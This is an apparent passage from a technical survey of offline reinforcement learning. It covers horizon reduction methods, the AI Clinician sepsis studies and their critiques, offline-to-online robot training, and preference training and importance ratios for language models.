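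One remedy is to collect more varied data. Park and colleagues compared logs from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. Noisier logs contain worse actions but cover more states, and IQL generally did better when trained on them.

For users who cannot change the data, the researchers propose two remedies that act while the policy is in use. On-the-fly policy extraction adjusts each action before the robot carries it out:

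a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

The gradient ∇ₐQ gives the direction in which the Q-value rises fastest, and β sets the size of the adjustment. Test-time training instead updates the policy's parameters so that its actions have higher Q-values in the states it reaches, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Both methods leave the Q-function fixed and use no new rewards. They outperformed standard IQL in many of the eight tasks, often by a large margin.

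Both remedies rely on Q-values in states that training did not cover. Their success suggests that the Q-functions generalized better than the policies did on these tasks. Neither remedy would help the clinic, because its log already contains the severe state and state shift only makes that state more common. Following the fixed Q-function more closely would give Y to even more of the severe patients.

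### Training a policy to return to logged states

Another approach trains the policy to handle unfamiliar states. In DAgger, an expert specifies what to do in the states the learner reaches. An offline learner has no expert, but it can create slightly unfamiliar states and work out which actions would lead back to states in the log.

State deviation correction, a 2022 method, adds a little random noise to a logged state. One learned model predicts where the policy's action would lead from the noisy state, and another predicts which states normally follow the original state in the log. Training penalizes the difference between the two predictions, using the same measure (MMD) that BEAR applies to actions.

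Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar correction into CQL. They use an inverse dynamics model, which takes two states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. The method, contextual CQL, works as follows:

1. Take a logged transition from s to s′ and disturb the first state to get ŝ = s + βε, where ε is random noise and β is small.
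2. Use the inverse model to predict an action that would lead from ŝ to s′.
3. Raise the Q-value of that action in ŝ and lower the Q-value of the action that the policy would take there.
4. Train the policy to prefer actions with high Q-values in both the original and the disturbed states.

The Bellman error still uses only the original transitions, and with no disturbance the method is approximately ordinary CQL. On hopper-medium-replay, a log of everything a partly trained program experienced, contextual CQL scored 101.2, state deviation correction 48.2, and CQL 48.6. On halfcheetah-random, all three scored about 36. The CQL scores on Walker2d match those in the 2020 CQL paper, including the 98.7 that looks like a copying error. If the researchers did not rerun CQL, other differences between the programs may explain part of the gap.

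Both methods use small disturbances, so they prepare the policy only for states close to those in the log, and a policy may drift much further away. The inverse model must also extrapolate, since it learns from undisturbed states. Returning to logged states can be a poor choice if the recorded behaviour there was bad. Jiang and colleagues criticize state deviation correction for this reason, and their analysis suggests that contextual CQL also gives weight to the immediate reward.

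### Tasks that a billion transitions do not solve

A larger log covers more states, so more data might remove both problems. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with logs of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. Most earlier benchmarks used about 1 million.

The four simulated tasks came from the OGBench benchmark. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes into position. In two others, it presses buttons to solve a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. Scripts produced the logs by randomly moving cubes, pressing buttons or walking to places. The learner then had to reach goals that the scripts had not been given.

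To reduce other difficulties, the researchers gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images and dropped some goals that might have required generalizing beyond the data. On smaller versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, standard methods generally improved with more data. This suggests that the scripts' behaviour was varied enough to learn from.

The standard methods soon stopped improving on the harder versions. The table gives percentage success rates for the 20-button puzzle. SAC+BC is closely related to TD3+BC, and the last two methods use longer steps between backups, as explained below.

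| Method | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 8 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| SAC+BC | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |

IQL and SAC+BC level off near 20% because they usually reach one of the five test goals and never the other four. In the task with eight cubes, IQL, SAC+BC, contrastive learning and behaviour cloning all scored 0 at every dataset size. SAC+BC still could not master these tasks with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the usual number. Changes to the learning rate, the number of Q-networks, the batch size and the length of training helped on one task at most.

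### How bias builds up over many backups

Park and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the horizon. In ordinary Q-learning, a reward 1,000 decisions away reaches the first decision only through about 1,000 backups, and each backup can add an error. An n-step target reduces the number of backups by adding up the rewards of n consecutive logged steps before it uses an estimate:

r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

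If the fitted value exceeds its target by e after every n-step backup, the bias b in the value of an early decision in a very long task satisfies b = e + γⁿ · b, so b = e/(1 − γⁿ). The table uses e = 0.001 and the researchers' discount factor, γ = 0.999.

| Logged steps per target | Backups over 1,000 decisions | Bias of an early decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.02 |

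If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, no true value can exceed 1. One-step targets can therefore produce a bias as large as the full range of true values, even though each fit is almost exact. Real errors vary in size and direction, so they may partly cancel.

Action chunks also reduce the number of backups. The policy chooses a block of several actions, and the Q-function rates the whole block. The logged rewards then follow from exactly the actions that the Q-function is rating. But the policy cannot react to anything that happens before the block ends. A clinic that chose two treatments as a block would have to choose the second before knowing whether the patient had become severe. There is also less data for each block, since only two or three patients in the clinic's log received B followed by Y.

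To test the effect of the horizon without any distribution shift, Park and colleagues built a task called combination-lock. Its states form a line, and each offers two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The log covers all states and both actions evenly. The researchers compared one-step and 64-step targets for DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states.

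One-step DQN's success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. Errors can therefore accumulate even when the log has complete coverage.

One-step DQN and 64-step DQN used different logs, each chosen to suit the method. The log for 64-step DQN contained runs of 64 actions that were either all correct or all wrong, and one-step DQN did worse on that log than on the one chosen for it. The advantage of long targets therefore depended on a log with long stretches of correct behaviour.

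*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a related effect outside offline learning. Lengthening a task without changing its decision rules was enough to destabilize the training of language-model agents. The paper attributes this to difficulty exploring and identifying which actions led to the result.

### SHARSA plans through intermediate states

Even with perfect values, a policy for a long task can be hard to learn, because the right action may depend on the whole route to a distant goal. Park and colleagues therefore designed SHARSA to shorten the horizon for both the values and the policy. At each decision it works in three steps:

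1. A generative model, trained by behaviour cloning, proposes 32 intermediate states that lie 25 or 50 steps ahead, depending on the task.
2. A Q-function trained with n-step SARSA targets rates these states, and SHARSA takes the best one as its subgoal.
3. A second cloned policy chooses an action that leads towards the subgoal.

Double SHARSA also draws several actions in the last step and picks the one with the highest value. Only SHARSA and double SHARSA had meaningful success on all four tasks, but neither mastered all of them.

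The table gives success rates with 1 billion transitions. They show that different horizons matter for different tasks. Like SHARSA, hierarchical cloning uses subgoals, but it learns no values.

| Method | Shorter horizon for | 20 buttons | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | neither | 16 | 0 |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | values | 71 | 0 |
| Hierarchical cloning | policy | 5 | 27 |
| SHARSA | both | 96 | 21 |

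The puzzle requires better values, while moving eight cubes requires subgoals. With 1 billion transitions, SHARSA's values did not help with the cubes, and plain hierarchical cloning scored slightly higher. SHARSA itself did better on that task with 100 million transitions, scoring 36. On the puzzle, it lost its advantage with 1 million transitions, scoring 0 while SAC+BC scored 17. However, the researchers tuned every method on the largest logs, which may have disadvantaged some methods on small ones.

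### When logged steps give the wrong values

An n-step target reflects what happened under the logged behaviour, which may differ from what the learned policy would do. In the clinic example, a two-step target runs from the first treatment to the final outcome. The target contains no estimates, so the false value of Y can no longer affect the first decision, and the learner correctly chooses A.

The same property is harmful when the physicians rarely choose the best treatment. If Y were an excellent treatment that few severe patients received, a learner with two-step targets would miss the plan "B, then Y", as the one-step method does. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SHARSA and other n-step methods implicitly assume that short stretches of the log are close to optimal.

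*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) tested how much this assumption matters by comparing four ways to compute targets while keeping the policy training the same. The scores are average success rates in percent on OGBench tasks.

| Source of the targets | 50 standard tasks | 25 tasks with noisy logs | 25 long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logged step | 35 | 23 | 5 |
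| Several logged steps | 52 | 23 | 13 |
| One-step simulator, run repeatedly | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| Universal horizon model | 55 | 39 | 22 |

Targets from several logged steps raised the average score from 35 to 52 on standard logs but brought no gain on noisy ones. In one group of tasks, where a robot arm handles various objects, the score with these targets fell from 76 on the standard log to 6 on a noisy one, while the score with one-step targets fell from 40 to 27.

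A universal horizon model directly predicts the state that the learned policy would reach after any given number of steps, whereas an ordinary simulator has to feed its own output back in for every step. This lets targets cover many steps while following the learned policy instead of the logged one. Errors can still accumulate, because the model learns its longer predictions from its shorter ones. Chung, Lee and Oh limit this by capping the number of steps and by using a logged action 30% of the time in model training. In the giant humanoid maze, the model scored only 10, compared with 46 for targets from several logged steps.

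Their comparison also includes MAC, which combines action chunks with a learned simulator. MAC scored 97 on the tasks with various objects, where IQL, ReBRAC and a newer method, FQL, scored between 28 and 56. But it scored 2 and 0 in the two humanoid mazes of the standard set. Chung and colleagues suspect that MAC, which draws candidate actions from the behaviour policy, has trouble when a robot has many joints.

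### Can a shorter horizon hide the best policy?

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shorter horizons can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, however much data there is. They construct three examples with learners that see only windows of H consecutive steps from a longer task.

In one example, the first action determines whether the final reward is 1 or 0, and all the steps in between look the same. If the windows begin after the first action and end before the reward, they are identical for both actions, so no learner can tell from them which action is better.

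In another example, the agent chooses between a greedy action and a patient one at each step. Each greedy action earns a reward of 1, but taking even one brings a large penalty at the end. With H = 10 and a penalty of 20, a policy that is always greedy collects 11 and then loses 20, for a total of −9, while a policy that is always patient gets 0. A learner that counts only the rewards before the penalty ranks the greedy policy higher.

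In the last example, the first action leads to one of two branches that end in different rewards. The learner's description of the states makes the branches look alike, and the windows again leave out both the first action and the end.

Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if policies with different total rewards always produce different windows. They argue that a shorter horizon is safe only under conditions like this, and that good benchmark scores cannot prove that they hold.

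The argument applies directly to learners that crop trajectories and ignore everything after the window. It is much weaker against n-step targets, because these begin with the action they evaluate and end with an estimated value for everything that follows. In the greedy example, the estimate for the last state would include the penalty of 20, and the next backup would carry it to earlier decisions.

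This works only if the state records whether the agent has been greedy. Otherwise, one-step backups fail too, because they assign the same value to states that look alike. A longer target can then help, because a target that reaches the end of the task includes the actual penalty. Park and colleagues use "horizon reduction" to mean making fewer backups, each covering more steps, whereas Nidadala and Guthi use it to mean showing the learner fewer steps of the task.

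### Joining two halves of a route

With n-step targets, the number of backups still grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the user must choose n. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, propose a method for goal-reaching tasks that avoids both. If an action always has the same result in the same state, the shortest route from s to a goal g cannot be longer than a route through an intermediate state w. When the value of a goal d steps away is γᵈ, this means that

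V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

The method estimates the value of a long route from the values of its two parts. Each round can double the length of the routes it covers, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 steps.

Choosing the best intermediate state w from all states would bring back the optimizer's curse. Transitive RL therefore uses only states that lie between s and g on the same logged trajectory, and replaces the maximum with an expectile, as IQL does. Performance fell substantially when the researchers used random intermediate states instead.

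Fewer rounds do not guarantee less bias, because the errors of the two parts add up. If every fit made the estimated distance too short by the same amount, the total error would still grow in proportion to the length of the route. The method has to estimate short routes accurately, so it gives them more weight in training.

On logs of 1 billion transitions, success rates in percent were as follows.

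| Task | One-step targets | Complete logged returns | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 13 | 37 | 51 |

Transitive RL also matched the best n-step variant on each task without requiring a choice of n. But it assumes that actions have predictable results and handles only tasks with a goal state. It is still an open question whether the idea extends to general rewards or can give unbiased value estimates when outcomes are random.

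### Policies that adapt in use

All these methods aim to finish learning before anyone uses the policy. Ni, Jain and colleagues question this aim in a September 2026 position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that when a policy can keep learning in use, offline training should produce an adaptive prior, a starting policy designed to improve through experience.

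Such a policy needs memory, so that its choices depend on earlier results as well as the current state. It must also explore, by giving some probability to actions that might be good but whose value is uncertain from the logged data, and correct itself when those actions turn out badly. Strong pessimism hinders exploration, because a policy that almost never takes an action is unlikely to discover that the action is good.

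A policy can adapt without changing its parameters, either by responding to the history of its interaction or with a planner that searches over possible futures before each action. Other methods update the parameters temporarily, as in test-time training, or fine-tune them for the long term. Methods such as Cal-QL continue training with new data, but Ni and colleagues want offline training to prepare the policy to adapt even when later experience is limited and its parameters stay fixed.

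They suggest Bayesian methods as one way to do this. A limited log is consistent with many possible environments, which match on the recorded actions but differ on the others. A policy trained to do well across all of them may try an uncertain action early, because the result can show which environment it is in.

In the clinic example, suppose such a policy starts with the pessimistic choice, A followed by X, but gives Y to the next 20 severe patients. If Y's true recovery rate is 0.3, about four fewer of them recover than would have with X. If the rate is 0.8, as estimated from the log, the clinic can switch to B followed by Y and raise its overall recovery rate from 0.68 to 0.78, or 100 more recoveries for every 1,000 patients. If the clinic adopts Y only when at least 11 of the 20 recover, it makes the wrong choice less than 2% of the time in either case.

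A policy that never tries Y would never get this gain. If Y were bad, on-the-fly extraction and test-time training would not make the correction, because they keep the Q-function fixed and don't use new outcomes. The trial works only if the policy's memory carries over from one patient to the next and the outcomes arrive soon enough to guide later treatment.

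## Hospital records, robots and language models, 2018 to 2026

Researchers working with hospital records, robots and language models all start from logged data, but they differ in how soon they can find out whether a learned policy works. Trying out a new policy is hard to arrange in a hospital, where a wrong guess can harm a patient. A robot can usually repeat a failed attempt, although each attempt takes time and may break something. A language model can write thousands of new answers within minutes.

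### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Physicians treat these patients with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels. They still disagree about how much of each to give and when. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, derived a policy for these two treatments from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital:

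1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups, which served as the states.
3. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions.
4. They estimated the chance of each next state by counting transitions in the log, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
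5. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. They then computed the best policy for this model.

They did this for 500 different clusterings, estimated the value of each resulting policy by weighted importance sampling on Boston patients held back from training, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit. They then evaluated that policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the physicians. Ignoring the discount, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, while 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The policy recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, and physicians had given them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

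The second set of hospitals protects against the optimizer's curse from picking one policy out of 500, but not against errors that affect both sets of records. The rule in step 4 would have removed Y from the clinic's log, where four patients recovered on Y and one did not. But such a rule can also create a false value. If physicians had given Y to 12 patients and nine had recovered, dropping rare transitions one at a time would discard the three failures and leave Y with a recovery rate of 100%.

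### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, had described in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) how such estimates can mislead. They used the same Boston database, also with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested their own learned policy on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the recommended treatment at every step, so the other records had zero weight in the estimate. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13.

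Long stays drop out because they give the policy more chances to disagree with the physicians. If a policy matches the physicians' choice 70% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it matches about 24% of four-step stays but only 1% of 13-step stays. Even a policy that always gave the physicians' most common treatment matched just 167 patients from start to finish.

One of the weighted estimators produced its highest value for a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had needed neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

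The AI Clinician paper avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that its policy takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, though some count for very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, and physicians choose the treatments being compared equally often, a single disagreement with the policy makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would.

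Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. There were almost no records of similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm could mistakenly predict that doing little would work better.

Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence for a policy. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the highest doses, so the difference between a patient's dose and the recommendation mainly reflected how much the patient had received, and therefore how ill the patient was.

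### A critique and a reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar result in the AI Clinician paper. In most of its 500 models, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the physicians' treatment. They argued that the evaluation leaves out hard cases. If a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the physicians, but it hardly affects the AI policy's score if that policy would have chosen a different treatment.

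They also built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for several hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. They objected to the four-hour steps as well. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a single step may contain both the drug and the normal blood pressure it produced. A program could learn from such records to give the drug to patients whose blood pressure is already normal.

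In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient's record proves little. They agreed that the no-drug policy scores well because its estimate comes from the healthiest patients. They argued that this effect could not explain their own policy's score, because their policy gives more vasopressors than physicians do. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, physicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

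In the other 237 states, the recommended action was rarer, as Y was in the clinic, at 2.9%. The reply also reports that simulated patients in the model had a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the 22.5% in the data. But these simulations followed the physicians' policy, so they test the model where records are plentiful, not where the AI policy differs from the physicians'. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that little can be inferred about such cases. They described the system as a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use, and called for prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients.

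### Causes that the records leave out

A larger log would help when few patients match, but not when the reasons for treatment are unrecorded. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier and still do worse. Early fluids look harmful unless the analysis accounts for how ill these patients were.

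Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half robust and half frail, but its records do not show who is frail. Physicians can tell, and they give a drug mainly to the frail patients.

| | Robust patients | Frail patients | Recovery rate in the log | True rate if everyone were treated this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 320, of whom 60% recover | 480, of whom 30% recover | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| No drug | 180, of whom 50% recover | 20, of whom 10% recover | 0.46 | 0.30 |

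The drug helps both groups, yet patients without it recover more often in the log. This can mislead even a pessimistic learner as the data grow. With the Hoeffding penalty from the earlier section, giving the drug scores slightly higher than withholding it, at 0.377 to 0.373. With ten times as many patients, the penalties shrink and the learner wrongly chooses to withhold the drug, which now scores 0.433 against 0.406 for giving it.

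End-of-life decisions are another hidden cause. When physicians recognize that a patient is dying, they may stop treatment, so the log shows little treatment followed by death. The exclusion criteria in the 2018 study were meant to exclude such patients. In a later viewpoint, *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) warn that recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions of this kind, and that current models cannot distinguish reversible sepsis from sepsis that is part of dying. They also question whether survival should be the only goal, as it is with a reward of +100 or −100.

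### Later medical studies

In a simulator, researchers can check an estimate of a policy's performance by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers learned a sepsis treatment policy from simulated records and estimated its performance in two ways, by weighted importance sampling and with a learned model. When they ran the policy in the simulator, it did much worse than either estimate.

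*Position* (2024), which calls for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results changed considerably with the evaluation measure and the definitions of states and rewards. Random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Only two actions were available each hour, starting vasopressin or not starting it. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

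| In the other hospitals | Physicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower for patients whose treatment was similar to the rule. For example, if 40% of the patients whose treatment differed had died, about 35% of the others would have died.

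With two actions instead of 25, the rule has fewer ways to disagree with physicians, and four separate sets of records provide better evidence than one. But the rule would give vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as the physicians did, so it relies on predictions for patients whom physicians had chosen not to give the drug. The data also lacked the source of the infection and the time taken to control it, both of which could affect treatment and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for hidden causes, although such checks can reveal bias without ruling it out. One tested whether the rule was associated with deaths in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, which it could not plausibly influence.

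Some recent studies apply the methods of the earlier sections to hospital data. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) uses records of 29,270 patients to develop a method for choosing among 343 combinations of ventilator settings. Like BCQ, the method excludes settings that physicians would be unlikely to choose. It sets the threshold for exclusion on a separate group of patients so that a specified share of the physicians' actual choices would pass, but this guarantee does not cover patient outcomes.

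Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty to IQL for states and actions that are far from others in the log. On the Boston sepsis data, agreement with physicians in the last steps of treatment rose from 75% to 86%, while overall agreement fell from 69% to 64%. The new policy's choices also had slightly higher Q-values than the physicians' choices, but those Q-values came from the learner itself. The clinic's faulty learner would pass the same test, because its value estimate for Y is 0.3 higher than its estimate for X.

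Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, note that earlier work often used procedures that can overfit policies and evaluate them inaccurately. They propose a standard procedure and demonstrate it on diuretic treatment for patients with sudden breathlessness, using only past records.

### Tests with physicians and patients

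After the 2018 paper, the news article *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the team planned a trial in UK hospitals. A later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, presented physicians with the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios rather than during live care.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also used patient cases. Experts rated every combination of doses, and the study compared how often physicians chose the best-rated treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following the advice. This matters for distribution shift because physicians may follow, adjust or reject a recommendation, so the policy in use differs from both the learned policy and the physicians' earlier one and leads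 to its own mix of patients. An estimate that assumes physicians always follow the advice is therefore an estimate for a policy that no hospital will use.

No trial appears to have reported whether patients survive more often when physicians use a sepsis policy learned from records. In diabetes, Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023) learned a policy for insulin doses from hospital records and tested it prospectively on 16 inpatients. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no control group, and blood glucose often improves during a hospital stay anyway.

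Randomized trials are easier to run where mistakes do little harm. Lee, Hegde and colleagues ran a large trial of a program that encourages physical activity (*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### When a robot starts to collect its own data

Offline training can give a robot a usable policy before it begins to practice, but the change from logged to new data can damage that policy. In the Cal-QL experiments described earlier, the damage came from value estimates that were far too low. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, found that estimates that are too high can also make performance drop.

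Researchers trained a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with CQL on data from a partly trained policy, then continued training with SAC, which has no pessimism penalty. When they used only new experience in the second stage, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. The robot entered states unlike those in the logged data, where its Q-function was unreliable, and the resulting updates made a working policy worse.

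Putting old and new experience into one pool and sampling uniformly from it prevented the early drop but made learning slow. If the pool holds a million logged transitions and 10,000 new ones, only about 1% of the samples are new.

The first remedy, balanced replay, samples each transition in proportion to

w(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

where the two terms are the frequencies of a state and action in the new data and in the log. A neural network estimates this ratio from samples. The method therefore favours new transitions along with those old ones that resemble what the robot is doing now.

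Suppose the clinic treats 50 new patients with "B, then Y". Forty become severe, and 12 of those recover. The ratio calculated earlier for severe patients on Y is 160, and balanced replay uses it as the priority for both the 40 new records and the five old ones. Together these records contain 16 recoveries among 45 patients, so the estimate for Y falls from 0.8 to 0.36, well below the estimate for X. With even sampling, only about 4% of the updates at stage 2 would involve these patients. A table of values would reach the same average with either method, but a neural network would correct its estimate much more slowly with even sampling.

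The second remedy is to train several CQL agents offline and average their Q-functions, so that one agent's overestimate has less influence. To test whether pessimism helps, Lee and colleagues also started agents from the same policy with two Q-functions, one pessimistic and one not. On random data, which covers many actions, the choice made little difference. On data from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies, the agent without the pessimistic Q-function lost its good initial policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point.

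This is consistent with the Cal-QL results, because in both cases the estimates for familiar and unfamiliar actions were out of proportion to each other. An unfamiliar action can look better than it should because its own estimated value is too high or because the estimates for familiar actions are too low.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a combination of old and new data for π\*0.6, which it presented in November 2025. The model receives camera images and a written instruction, and controls a robot's arms. Its training has four parts:

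1. The company first trains the model on demonstrations of many tasks, together with a value function that predicts how far the robot is from completing a task.
2. The robot attempts the task on its own, and a human operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. The value function labels each action according to whether it led to more progress than expected. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, with the label as an additional input.
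4. In use, the robot always receives the label for a good action.

The last two steps resemble return-conditioned learning, but the label describes a single action instead of the return of a whole attempt, so a good action in a failed attempt can still be labeled good. Like the corrections in DAgger, the operator's corrections show what to do in states that the robot reached through its own mistakes.

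Physical Intelligence reported that this training more than doubled hourly completions of some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. People still had to reset the scene, judge whether attempts had succeeded and step in when needed.

### Language models and fixed preference data

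When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding the same token to the same text always gives the same next state, so lucky outcomes like those for Y can't occur within an answer. But almost every state is new, because even two plausible choices at each of 40 tokens allow about a trillion possible texts. An early change also affects everything that follows. A model that makes an arithmetic slip in the first line of a solution must continue from a line that may never have appeared in its training examples.

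Developers often train models on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers and a record of which one a person or another program preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from a fixed set of such pairs without generating new answers. It minimizes

−log σ(β · [log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model.

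This loss depends only on the two logged answers. Here is a simplified case with one pair:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Trained model 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Trained model 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |

Both trained models make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But the second model almost always writes an answer that nobody has judged. A method that samples fresh answers would produce these unjudged answers immediately, and they could then be scored.

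In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Yunhao Tang and colleagues (2024) found that training on fresh answers generally gave better results than training on fixed data when the resulting models were equally far from the starting model. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data fully explained the difference, and using larger models did not remove it. Models trained on fixed pairs became good at telling better answers from worse ones but were less good at writing good answers.

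In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates training answers receives the latest parameters. Occasional updates worked about as well as continuous ones, and both worked far better than training on a fixed set of answers.

### Importance ratios for tokens and whole answers

Even training on fresh answers involves some distribution shift. For efficiency, a program usually generates a large batch of answers and then updates the model several times, so the later updates use answers from an older version. PPO and GRPO, two common methods, correct for this with a ratio for each token:

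ρₜ = π_new(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is token t. They also clip the ratio, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its old value in a single batch. Like the policy gradient of Degris and colleagues, this corrects action shift but not state shift. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

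Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s(y) = [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/L)

where L is the number of tokens. In the example, this gives 1.01 instead of 21,000. Taking the root discards most of the correction, so GSPO does not make the old answers statistically equivalent to new ones. It measures the average change per token, and clipping then applies to the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that this fits the reward, which also applies to the whole answer.

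"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" reports that GSPO is more stable than GRPO, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. In one such model, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after a single update. Such changes can make the probability ratios of individual tokens jump even when the probability of the whole answer has changed only slightly.

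A shift can occur even before the first update. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. Because the two programs round numbers and order calculations differently, they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. If the probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token answer differs by a factor of about 22,000. In practice the differences partly cancel, but they can still destabilize training.

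One remedy is to multiply each update by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, capped to prevent extreme weights. Another is to reduce the difference itself. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, replaced the usual 16-bit number format with one that has eight times finer steps, which greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable.

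### Logs of tasks with many turns

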